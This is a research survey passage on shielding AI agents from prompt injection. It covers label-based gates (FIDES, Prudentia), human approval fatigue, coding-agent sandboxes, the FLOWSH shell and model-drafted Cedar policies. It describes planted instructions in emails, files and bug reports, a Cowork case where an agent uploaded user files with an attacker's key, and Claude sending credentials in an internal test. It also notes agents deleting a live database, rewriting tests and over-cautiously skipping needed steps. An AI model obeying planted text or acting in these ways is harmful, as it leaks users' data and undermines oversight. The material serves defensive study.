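CaMeLoT may help more with programs that are safe but unfinished. It can derive requirements from the user's request, such as that the program must be able to reach the step that sends the email. A program that fetches the data and stops, like those MiniMax-M2.7 wrote, would fail that check, and the model could try again before any tool had run. In 20 hand-made cases, requirements derived this way accepted every correct program and rejected every faulty one. Nikolaou and colleagues planted the faults themselves, so the test gives little indication of how many of a real model's unfinished programs the check would catch.

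## Planning around data labels to reduce human approvals

If a user is there to approve the calls that CaMeL's policies block, one drawback of a label-based gate is how often it interrupts that user. An agent can interrupt the user less often by arranging its work so that untrusted data reaches it late or not at all. On AgentDojo, a planner that did this with GPT-5 needed about a seventh as many approvals as an agent that asked before every consequential action, and it completed more tasks.

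### How labels spread

That planner builds on FIDES, a system from Microsoft. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. As in CaMeL, combined data inherits the labels of its sources. It is untrusted if any source is, and the permitted readers are those who may read all of them:

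{Ana, Ben, Cho} ∩ {Ben, Cho, Dee} = {Ben, Cho}

The model's context, meaning all the text it currently sees, also has labels. Each call the model proposes inherits these labels, because nobody can tell which part of the text prompted it. One untrusted email therefore marks every later call as untrusted, even if the email is harmless.

Two policies then use the labels. A consequential action, such as a payment, may run only if the context is trusted. A tool that sends data may run only if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

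### One errand in two orders

Suppose a user writes, "Pay Anna the $40 I owe her, and tell me if I have any urgent emails." Anna's account number is in the user's contact list, which counts as trusted. A simple agent with data labels could do the two tasks in either order.

| Step | Emails first | Payment first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the emails; the context becomes untrusted | Looks up Anna's account; the context stays trusted |
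| 2 | Looks up Anna's account; the context stays untrusted | Pays Anna; no approval needed |
| 3 | Pays Anna; approval needed | Reads the emails; the context becomes untrusted |
| 4 | Answers the user | Answers the user |

The agent makes the same three calls with the same arguments in both orders. In the first, the gate can't rule out that an email influenced the payment, so a human has to approve it. In the second, the agent pays before reading any emails.

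FIDES makes the order matter less. Like CaMeL, it keeps the email text in a variable outside the planning model's context, so the context stays trusted. But FIDES hides only data that would taint the context, and it lets the planner open a variable and taint the context, which CaMeL does not. In this example, the planner could leave the variable closed, have the quarantined model pick out the urgent emails, and pay Anna before or after that step.

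No order of tool calls reduces approvals for a request like "Pay whoever asked for money in my emails." Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-dependent, because the right calls depend on what the agent reads. They make up about 43% of AgentDojo's bank and Slack tasks, but only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks.

### What FIDES costs when nobody can approve

Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no attacks. No one was available to approve actions that the policies blocked, so the agents had to work without them.

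| Setting | No protection | Simple agent with labels | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Bank | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Across the four settings, success averaged 84% without protection, 42% with labels alone and 50% with FIDES. FIDES did worse than the simple agent only on travel tasks. The policies let many travel tools run in an untrusted context, so hiding the data helped little there, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

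The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the unprotected agent and none against either agent with policies. But they had labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has no list of the attacks it will face, and if it wrongly labels a field as trusted, text planted there can steer the agent freely.

### Counting approvals

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* objects to comparing 84% with 50%. In practice, people often guard against attacks by approving an agent's consequential actions one by one. The 84% is then a score with unlimited approvals, while the 50% is a score with none. The paper therefore counts approvals as

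load = Σ v(i), summed over the completed tasks i

where v(i) is the number of calls in task i that break a policy and so need a person's consent. Failed tasks don't count, on the grounds that a user would probably have stopped the agent. An agent that fails more often can therefore seem to need less supervision, so the load only makes sense next to the success rate.

The paper's own agent, Prudentia, adds three things to FIDES. The tool descriptions state which calls need a trusted context, and the planner tracks its own label. Before the planner opens a variable, it has to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. When it opens one, it can ask the user to endorse the data, and if the user does, the data's label changes to trusted.

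Endorsement saves the most approvals when one document leads to many actions. If an email lists ten tasks that each require a consequential call, a tainted agent needs ten approvals, but only one if the user endorses the email. The planner can also skip endorsement if it expects no consequential calls. In one run, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a password reset link, and the agent read the untrusted text and answered without interrupting the user.

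In that run, the search for the link returned a second email, from a similarly named AOL address. The policies treat a reply to the user as inconsequential, so they would not have stopped the agent from passing on a link from the second email.

### Prudentia's results

The table gives averages over five runs of AgentDojo with GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. All four agents could ask for approval.

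| Agent | Completed, unlimited approvals | Completed with no approvals | Approvals on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52 |
| Same agent with labels | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7 |

Prudentia interrupted the user about once for every ten tasks it completed. With at most one approval per task, it already completed 79.5%.

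The gain depends on the model. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19 approvals compared with 37 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks when approvals were unlimited. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks without approval compared with 50.3% for FIDES, and needed 24 approvals compared with 8. Only fairly strong reasoning models seem to plan well around labels.

It also costs more. With GPT-4o, the average task cost 3.9 to 6.3 cents, depending on the setting, about four to ten times as much as with the simple agent with labels. For most office work, that is still much cheaper than interrupting someone.

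On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on browser agents, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. Against the unprotected agent, 15% to 61% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and website. But the only user tasks in WASP are posting a comment and upvoting a post, which suit the method very well because the agent never needs to read untrusted text to do either.

Labels can replace approvals only as a defence against attacks. An agent in a fully trusted context may still misread the request and pay Anna $400, and the labels won't show the mistake. A company that uses approvals to catch ordinary mistakes would need to keep some of those approvals.

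### Whether people read what they approve

No attack succeeds in Prudentia's AgentDojo tests, partly because the paper assumes that a person would reject any harmful call. The evidence on whether people reject such calls is discouraging.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't show that they approve carelessly, since most of the commands are probably safe. The company commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic used the results to promote an automated reviewer.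 But the decline within sessions is consistent with approval fatigue.

Other studies describe the same habit. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users choose this setting because they would otherwise get hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script doesn't show what is in the script.

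Prudentia would largely solve the problem of too many prompts, but Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gives a reason to doubt that the number of prompts is the only problem. 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, and then saw only the prompts their rules called for.

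The second group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. Part of the difference may be that people could ban the kinds of action they strongly disliked, so they were never asked about them. But even counting those bans, the second group stopped 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the first. They had also put off most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

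Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes, and many of the unrequested actions were mild or helpful, so the study provides little evidence about how people would treat a payment to a stranger. It does suggest that showing people fewer prompts doesn't automatically make them read each one more carefully.

This matters especially for endorsement. If an attacker has added an eleventh item to the to-do list, a user who endorses the email without reading it has approved that item too, and won't be prompted about it again. On the other hand, people may take a single larger decision more seriously. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, though often perhaps because they want the work done differently, not because they see a danger. Labels also make it possible for prompts to show where data came from, as *Optimizing Agent Planning* suggests. A user might well hesitate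 if the prompt showed that an account number came from an unknown sender's email, but the paper did not test this.

### Exceptions to the label rules

If people approve most of what they see, designers have a reason to let more actions through without asking. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), a revised version of *The LLMbda Calculus*, examines the exceptions that label systems make and how each one weakens the guarantee.

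FIDES makes an exception for short answers. Suppose the user wants the agent to create a calendar event if any of three emails contains a meeting request. The planner's next step depends on the content of those emails. FIDES can limit the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and a policy can then allow the planner to act on the answer, because a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an attacker's instruction.

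The attacker can still write an email that makes the answer yes. A choice among n fixed options gives the attacker at most log₂ n bits of influence, which is one bit for a yes-or-no question and three bits for eight options. The bits add up if the agent asks several questions, and 20 yes-or-no answers allow more than a million combinations. The guarantee therefore weakens from "untrusted data can't affect this action" to "untrusted data can affect it only a little". Whether that is acceptable depends on the question. If the agent asks "Is this invoice genuine?", one bit is all an attacker needs. Costa and colleagues left this exception switched off in their tests, and Garby and colleagues have not yet proved a formal bound for their version of it.

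The guarantee FIDES provides also doesn't cover what an agent's choice of action reveals. The labels follow secret data that the agent copies into a call. But if an agent reads a confidential test result and then books an appointment at a cancer clinic, anyone who sees the booking can guess the result, even though the agent copied nothing. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because a rule strict enough to prevent it would in effect ban every publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

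Prudentia's policies add an exception for sending data. A message may go out if the recipients are allowed to read it, or if the agent was in a trusted context when it decided to send it. The second condition assumes that the user wanted the data sent. Planted text can't cause a leak this way, but the model can still cause one by attaching the wrong file.

The broadest exception is to endorse, or relabel as trusted, text that could contain anything, such as an account number. In Garby and colleagues' banking agent, the model, not a person, writes the endorsements into its program before it sees any untrusted data. They proved that endorsing data this way can't make secret data public, so the confidentiality guarantee still holds, but the agent loses its protection against text planted in the endorsed data.

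The benefit was modest and, with so few tasks, could be due to chance. On Qwen3.7-plus, the agent completed 36 of 48 runs with endorsement and 30 without it. On MiMo-v2.5, it completed 31 with endorsement and 26 without. Both attacks that succeeded against the agent involved the same task, in which the user asks it to pay the bill in a file whose contents the attacker has replaced. Without endorsement, the gate would have blocked this payment, but also the payment of a genuine bill.

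### Steering a blocked agent

An agent that understands why a call failed may find a permitted alternative without asking anyone. In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) build a gate that gives the agent this information. Their harness stores the user's request, each tool's inputs and each tool's results as rows in database tables. It treats a proposed call as a new row, and rules state which earlier rows its values may come from.

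In the main example, a user wants to buy a shirt again. The agent has to open the user's emails to get a verification code for the checkout, and one email tells it to buy diet pills. In a simple label system, reading the emails would taint the purchase. Here, the rule requires only that the product in the cart match the shirt in the user's order history, so the gate blocks the pills and allows the shirt without human approval. The protection is narrower, though, because the rule checks the product and not the quantity. An email that told the agent to buy ten shirts would get past it.

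When the gate blocks a call, it shows the agent which rule the call broke and which tables contain acceptable values. The agent then writes a database query that takes the value from those tables, so the gate can check where the value came from.

The feedback had a large effect on task success in AgentDyn, a harder extension of AgentDojo. With Qwen3-235B as the agent, ending the run at the first violation lowered task success by 36.2 points compared with no defence. A generic message that the agent had broken a policy lowered it by 10.5 points, while the specific message raised it by 6.5, to 61%. The attack success rate was roughly 0% with all three responses. Feedback helped much less with LeanGuard. This is perhaps because many of the calls it denied had no acceptable version, whereas an agent that has tried to buy diet pills can still buy the shirt.

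Summers and colleagues also tested nine other defences on AgentDyn, including CaMeL. Each either completed far fewer tasks or let many attacks through. Across five open-weight models, their own system raised average success on AgentDojo's office tasks by 12.7 points and cut successful attacks by 23.7 points. On AgentDyn, it raised task success by 6.5 points and cut successful attacks by 40.9 points.

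These gains in usefulness probably come mostly from rescuing hijacked agents, because the test cases pair user tasks with attacks. The results don't show whether the rules help or hurt when there is no attack. Kimi K2.5 was already almost perfect on the office tasks without the gate, and it completed fewer of them with the gate because some rules were too strict.

The rules also give the agent a lot of help with the task. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote them separately for each task, from a few examples that people had corrected. A weaker agent can learn how to do the job from a message such as "Buy shirt from order history", so some of the improvement may come from Opus's understanding of the task.

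The 0% attack success rate on AgentDyn is also not a guarantee. The benchmark's attacks often put the planted instruction in the same document as information the agent needs, so the gate can't require a trusted source instead. In these cases, the gate uses a language model to check whether the text contains instructions aimed at the agent, and that model can be wrong.

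## Coding agents: sandboxes and controlled shells

FIDES and Prudentia depend on knowing what each tool does. An email tool sends a message, so a gate can check the recipient and the labels before the call runs. Coding agents do much of their work through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. One shell command can search a file, delete a folder, upload a database or start another program that does all of these, and it is often hard to tell from the command's text what it will do. This is why LeanGuard stopped so many shell commands in its attack tests.

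The usual way to constrain a coding agent is a sandbox, which limits the files and websites that commands can reach and lets the agent act freely within those limits.

### Rules that match a command's text

A simpler gate compares the text of each command with a list of patterns. It might allow anything that starts with the name of the test program and block anything that contains the command for deleting files. Such rules are deterministic and easy to read, but they block some harmless commands and allow some harmful ones.

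Lists of forbidden commands miss harmful ones because many different commands have the same effect, and no list covers them all. A command can also start a script, and the rule checks only the script's name. For example, a harmless command that runs the tests can become harmful if someone, possibly the agent itself, changes what the test files do. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, lets users write rules that allow, forbid or require approval for commands based on how they begin, and these rules have the same weakness.

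The same rules block harmless commands too. A ban on deletion stops the agent from deleting its own temporary files. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a command that sets a variable before running the tests can trigger a permission prompt even if the user has let commands run freely in the sandbox. Anthropic says the variable can change which program runs, though it usually doesn't.

Many users respond to the prompts by writing very broad rules. 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏* (roughly, "Five days until Claude Code defaults to auto mode, with Anthropic paying the extra cost") reports Anthropic's figures for June 2026. By then, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Of those users, 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any command that begins with the name of an interpreter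 such as Python. Allowing Python is hardly narrower than allowing everything, because Python will run whatever program the agent writes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had the same Python rule.

### Limiting files and network

A sandbox restricts what a running process can do, without interpreting the command that started it. The operating system blocks any attempt to open a forbidden file or connect to a forbidden site. The limits also apply to every program the command starts, so a script's name makes no difference.

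Claude Code's sandbox restricts commands' access to files and the network. By default, commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. They can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords, unless the user blocks those files. They can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay outside the sandbox, which checks the name of each site against a list of allowed sites that starts empty.

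Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced the sandbox in October 2025, explains why it needs both network and file limits. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could read the user's login keys and send them to an attacker. If only the network were limited, the agent could change a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox, and so get network access. The sandbox therefore blocks writes to certain files even within the project folder, such as scripts that run automatically when the user saves a version of the code.

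### Current defaults

Codex's sandbox is on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands have no network access and can write only to the workspace, which is the current project folder plus temporary folders. Codex asks for approval before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. The newer settings in OpenAI's *Permissions* also leave the network off unless the user enables it. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes the file and network limits as user-controlled.

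Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When a user turns it on, commands still go through the usual permission checks unless the user chooses a mode that skips them, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that in recent versions, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode, where a second model, rather than the user, reviews actions. A new user therefore gets a verifiable constraint by default in Codex but not in Claude Code.

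Commands can also run outside the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user or company has changed that setting. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent can ask to run it again outside. If a text rule allows the command, this second attempt runs without a prompt, so someone who has allowed everything that starts with "python" may have lost most of the sandbox's protection.

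### How many prompts a sandbox saves

In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. In an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues report that 9,280 of 10,000 Codex actions stayed within the sandbox and the other 720 would have interrupted the user. At that rate, a task with 200 actions would stop about 14 times. They also report that such interruptions lead some users to switch to full access, which removes the sandbox.

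Neither figure measures how many tasks the agents failed because of the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Docker, a common program for packaging and running software, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and neither do most programs that connect to a database. Users can let these programs run outside the sandbox, where its limits don't apply.

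### A bug fix that needs the network

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug reported on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss problems with it. The agent has to read the report, download a library, change the code and run the tests. With the network off, it can only change the code and run the tests.

Codex can ask for approval or search an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains, but the index probably doesn't include a bug report from this morning. The cloud version has internet access while a setup script installs libraries, but by default loses it before the agent starts work. This works for libraries the user listed in advance, but not for one the agent discovers it needs halfway through.

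The user could allow GitHub and the site that distributes the library. The agent can then finish the job, but it can also read text from strangers. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* illustrates prompt injection with almost the same task, in which the bug report contains hidden instructions. A site the agent can read may also accept uploads, so a hijacked agent could post the company's private code there.

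Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar leak from Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work. A file contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key for Anthropic's own service. The agent followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because Cowork can't work without access to that service. In Anthropic's words, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Anthropic fixed this with a filter that accepts only requests carrying the session's own key. That stops this leak, but a company would need to write a similar filter for every site that accepts uploads.

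### Tracking what a command has read

Whether a request to GitHub is safe depends partly on what the agent has read before it sends the request. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, describe a shell that takes this into account. It doesn't try to predict what a command will do. It runs the command in a sandbox, records which files it opens and which sites it contacts, and combines their labels:

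ℓ(command) = ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(every file opened) ⊔ ℓ(every site contacted)

The labels and the ⊔ operation that combines them are the same as in FIDES. If the agent puts the contents of a hidden variable into the command, the combined label also includes that variable's label. Everything the command prints or writes gets the combined label. FLOWSH stores each file's label with the file, so text the agent downloads today will still count as untrusted in a new session next week.

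In the bug fix, the report is public but untrusted, while the code is trusted but only the company's engineers may read it. Under the policy that Kim and colleagues tested, a command may contact any site if the information that has influenced it is all trusted or all public. The agent can download the library without approval until it has read both the report and the code. After that, any request to an outside site needs approval, because an instruction planted in the report could use the request to leak the code.

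FLOWSH handles files and network requests differently because only file changes can be undone. It keeps a command's file changes in a separate layer and checks them when the command finishes. The agent may change most files in the project folder regardless of what it has read, but changes to protected files or to files elsewhere on the computer need a trusted label or the user's approval. The user approves or rejects all the changes from one command together, since applying only some of them could leave the project broken. FLOWSH checks network requests before they are sent. It blocks a forbidden request and reports the site, and the agent can then ask for approval and try again. It also checks requests that only read a page, because the web address can contain private data.

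FLOWSH can do this for unfamiliar programs, as long as they work through files and the network connections it monitors. But it can't follow data inside a program, so if a command opens a private file and then sends a harmless request, FLOWSH treats the request as private. It also gives each site a single label, so a GitHub comment from a colleague gets the same label as one from a stranger. It ends every process when the command finishes, so the agent can't start a web server with one command and test it with the next.

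### FLOWSH against ordinary sandboxes

Kim and colleagues ran GPT-6.2 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, three times on each of their own 17 office and coding tasks and Terminal-Bench's 89 command-line tasks. They compared FLOWSH against an unrestricted agent, a standard sandbox modelled on Claude Code's, and a strict sandbox that blocks file changes and allows access only to sites that distribute software packages. They also tested putting labels on the agent alone, which treats all shell output as private and untrusted.

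In half of the runs, each setup had to ask a perfect approver before making any call it couldn't guarantee was safe. In the other half, no approver was available. The numbers in brackets are approvals per completed task.

| Setup | Own tasks, approver | Own tasks, no approver | Terminal-Bench, approver | Terminal-Bench, no approver | Successful attacks, no approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 96.1% (6.7) | 94.1% | 77.5% (9.7) | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
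| Standard sandbox | 76.5% (5.7) | 76.5% | 64.4% (10.0) | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% (0) | 47.1% | 1.9% (0) | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
| Labels on the agent alone | 60.8% (1.8) | 35.3% | 67.8% (9.4) | 21.3% | 0 of 32 |
| FLOWSH | 88.2% (1.2) | 58.8% | 67.8% (0.4) | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

FLOWSH needed far fewer approvals than the standard sandbox, but the comparison is somewhat unfair. The standard sandbox needed approval before every shell command because it can't guarantee that a command won't leak data. People mostly use sandboxes to avoid approval prompts, so the results without an approver are closer to normal use. In that setting, the standard sandbox completed more tasks than FLOWSH on both benchmarks, and only one attack got past it, though that attack succeeded in all three runs.

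The standard sandbox is probably less secure than that result suggests. The data-theft attacks tried to send data to the attacker's own server, which wasn't on the list of allowed sites. An attacker who used an allowed site, as in the Cowork case, might well have succeeded.

The attacks were also demanding because the experimenters let the attacker control everything the model wrote as soon as planted text reached it, so the model's own resistance could not help FLOWSH. But all 19 attack cases tried either to leak private data or to overwrite a protected file, the two things the policy is designed to prevent.

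Nearly all of the usefulness that FLOWSH lost on the 17 tasks was in those that mix private and untrusted data.

| Data the task needs | Runs | Completed with approver | Completed without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trusted, some of it private | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Public, some of it untrusted | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Some private and some untrusted | 27 | 21 | 6 |

The bug fix belongs in the last row, as does much other work on private code that uses material from the web. Even with the approver, six runs failed because the agent skipped a necessary step, such as opening a link in an untrusted bug report. The labels can apparently make an agent too cautious to try something the user would have allowed.

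On Terminal-Bench, FLOWSH with the approver failed 26 more runs than the unrestricted agent. Of its failures, 21 were in tasks that need a program to keep running in the background. Better engineering might recover most of those 21.

FLOWSH also slows agents down. A shell command took 0.4 to 1.0 seconds in Kim and colleagues' measurements, compared with less than 0.1 seconds without monitoring. Completed runs took 17–34% longer and used 17–55% more tokens. The tests also assumed a perfect approver, but real people approve most of what they see. FLOWSH can show the user which file or site a command would affect, but Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether this leads to better decisions.

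### Bounding reach and judging actions

A sandbox guarantees a limit on where harm can reach, no matter who gave the instruction. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt included instructions to read login credentials and send them to an outside server, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The model had little basis for detecting the attack because the instructions came from its user. A network limit that allowed only approved servers would still have blocked the upload, unless the outside server was on the approved list.

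The sandbox allows both good and bad actions inside its boundary. The agent can delete a day's unsaved work, add a security hole or rewrite a failing test so that it passes. Codex protects the project's saved history by making it read-only, so the agent probably has to ask before saving a new version. Someone has to review the code or rerun the original tests to catch the security hole or the rewritten test.

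FLOWSH's decisions also depend on what influenced an action, so it can allow a request to GitHub in one situation and block the same request in another. But it doesn't check whether the action is right. The tested policy lets an agent that has read a planted instruction change most files in the project, so an attacker could still get bad code into it. Like Prudentia's policies, it also lets an agent that has read only trusted data send private files anywhere, even by mistake. Kim and colleagues note that a company can remove this second permission, but would probably face more approval requests.

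The PocketOS deletion, in which an agent reached the live database with a key it had found, shows how the two guarantees differ. A sandbox with the network off would have prevented the deletion. FLOWSH, under the tested policy, would have allowed the request if the agent had read only trusted files. But if the agent's job had required access to that database, the company would have had to add the database's address to the sandbox's list. Neither system would then have distinguished a deletion from an ordinary query, so the company would also have needed to restrict what the key could do.

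## Who writes the rules: policies drafted by models and calls judged by models

Most engineers could write the single rule needed to restrict what one database key can do, but a hospital's or airline's policy has dozens of clauses in ordinary language. A deterministic gate can't apply these clauses until someone turns them into code. This is slow, so several groups have language models draft the rules. Google instead leaves the rules in plain English and has a model reread them at every tool call.

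Models make mistakes both when they draft policies and when they judge calls. People can find a mistake in a drafted rule before the agent starts work, because the rule's text doesn't change, whereas a model judge can make a new mistake on any call.

### A generator and two critics

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) describe a four-step pipeline that turns an agent's written instructions into rules in Cedar, AWS's policy language.

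1. An ordinary program reads the definitions of the agent's tools and produces a schema, which lists the tools, arguments and data types that a rule may mention.
2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reads the schema, the agent's instructions and the company's policy documents, and drafts the rules.
3. A strict checker, built from Cedar's own tools, rejects drafts that contain syntax errors or mention things missing from the schema, such as a tool that doesn't exist. It also looks for rules that conflict and rules that can never have any effect. Gemini sees the errors and gets up to three retries.
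4. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares the rules with the original text and criticises those that miss its intent, for example because they are too narrow or too loose. The strict checker can't do this, because a rule can be well formed and still forbid the wrong thing.

The criticism goes back to Gemini 3 Pro, and the loop ends when the rules pass both critics. From then on the Cedar engine decides each call without a model.

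Cedar keeps no record of earlier calls, so a separate program has to work out facts such as whether the user has confirmed a change. Neither critic checks that program. One of the rules forbids urgent orders unless the user has asked for urgency. The program checks for this by searching the user's messages for words such as "urgent", "hurry" and "right away", so the rule might well allow urgent orders after a doctor writes "This isn't urgent".

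### Replaying the medical tasks

Mondl and colleagues tried the pipeline on the medical policy from Hong and colleagues' study. They count 88 rules in it, 23 of which Hong and colleagues had coded by hand. The published Cedar set contains 39 prohibitions. According to the prohibitions' source notes, 19 come from the policy text, and Claude Opus 4.7 copied the other 20 from the code of Hong and colleagues' tools.

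The test replayed recorded agent runs through the new rules and counted the runs in which the rules would have blocked at least one call.

| Recorded runs | Runs | Runs with a block | Runs that tried to change a record | Of those, runs with a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, original web requests | 300 | 91 | 89 | 89 |
| Ordinary tasks, Hong and colleagues' tools | 300 | 173 | 84 | 79 |
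| Ordinary tasks, tools with their coded rules | 300 | 167 | 86 | 85 |
| Manipulative users, tools with their coded rules | 49 | 42 | 32 | 32 |

Mondl and colleagues take the high block rates as a sign that their rules cover more of the policy than the handwritten ones. They are probably right, but overly strict rules would also produce high block rates. In the third row, Hong and colleagues' agent had completed 67% of the tasks, or about 201 runs. The Cedar rules allowed every call in only 133 runs, so they must have blocked a call in at least 68 or so successful runs.

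Some of those successful runs may have broken the policy. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate who the patient is and get the user's confirmation before it changes a record. A live agent could have asked for confirmation and continued, but these runs were recordings, so the agent couldn't respond to a block. Mondl and colleagues say they measured how much of the policy the rules enforce, not how useful the agent remains.

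Other rules would interfere more with useful work. The policy requires the agent to stop after a tool error, report the failure and suggest safe next steps. The Cedar version bans any tool call right after an error, and it fired 346 times. The ban makes sense when a prescription has failed halfway, but it would also stop an agent from correcting a mistyped date in a search.

The pipeline's rules also allow anything that no rule forbids, so the agent can break any clause the drafting model overlooks. LeanGuard instead denies anything that no rule permits. Four of the policy's eight sections have no Cedar rules, because they concern things like how the agent presents itself and explains its clinical reasoning.

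### "Retrieve only what's needed"

One clause of the medical policy requires the agent to retrieve only what's needed. The published rule for this clause forbids any query for more than 50 records. Another reasonable translation would forbid queries for a kind of record the user hasn't mentioned. The examples below are invented.

| Request, and what the agent looks up | At most 50 records per query | Only kinds of record the user mentioned |
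|---|---|---|
| "What was her last potassium result?" One potassium result | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Chart all his blood sugar results since January." 180 results | **Blocked** | Allowed |
| "Can she take ibuprofen?" Her kidney tests and current medication | Allowed | **Blocked** |
| "What was her last potassium result?" Her 40 past diagnoses | Allowed | Blocked |
| "What was his last blood sugar result?" 5,000 blood sugar results | Blocked | Allowed |

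Each rule blocks one of the first three requests, which are legitimate, and allows one of the last two lookups, which are excessive. A hospital that adopted both rules would stop both excessive lookups but would also block the chart and the ibuprofen answer. An agent could also get around the limit of 50 by retrieving the 5,000 results in a hundred queries.

No checker can pick the right rule from the sentence alone, because the sentence doesn't specify how much is needed. Someone at the hospital has to decide, preferably using a list of real requests.

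Even a fairly clear clause can be turned into a wrong rule. The policy forbids urgent orders unless the user has asked for one, but an earlier version of the Cedar rules banned them even then. Mondl and colleagues replaced that rule. The published set still includes a rule, copied from the code of the benchmark's tools to match their behavior, that any stated priority must be "stat", the medical term for immediately. Under these two rules, an agent can't mark a routine test as routine. It has to leave the priority blank, which satisfies both rules, so they don't strictly contradict each other. A real hospital would presumably delete the "stat" rule.

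### Finding bad rules before they run

The checks in *NOMOS* give some idea of how often models draft faulty rules. Fixed code that compared the drafts with the tools' definitions repaired or rejected 37% of them for the airline and 13% for retail. One draft turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that authenticate users, so no conversation could have got past the first step. Another required the user's confirmation for eight tools that only read data. A stronger model made some of the same kinds of error, so better models don't remove the need for these checks.

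A rule can pass all of these checks and still block legitimate work. *NOMOS* replays the rules on recorded runs in which the agent completed its task without a gate, and flags any rule that would have refused at least 90% of the calls to some tool. During development, this caught a rule that refused 95.9% of such calls. The test requires almost no resources and would probably have flagged the Cedar rules on confirmation. Someone should review each flagged rule, but the rule may be correct, since the recorded agents may have been doing something the policy forbids.

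Errors of meaning need a different test. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* distinguishes coverage, meaning that every requirement in the text has a rule, from faithfulness, meaning that every rule follows from the requirement it cites. To test faithfulness, a model translates each rule back into plain language without access to the original sentence, and the system compares the translation with that sentence. If the model had the original, it might repeat it instead of describing what the rule does.

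*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tests back-translation on rules about who may access which records. The experimenters planted 120 errors in which a rule covered more than the sentence it came from, such as a whole patient record instead of one item in it. The check found 109 of them and wrongly flagged about 14 of the 610 correct rules (2.3%). A reviewer would therefore read about 123 flagged rules instead of all 730. Real drafting errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

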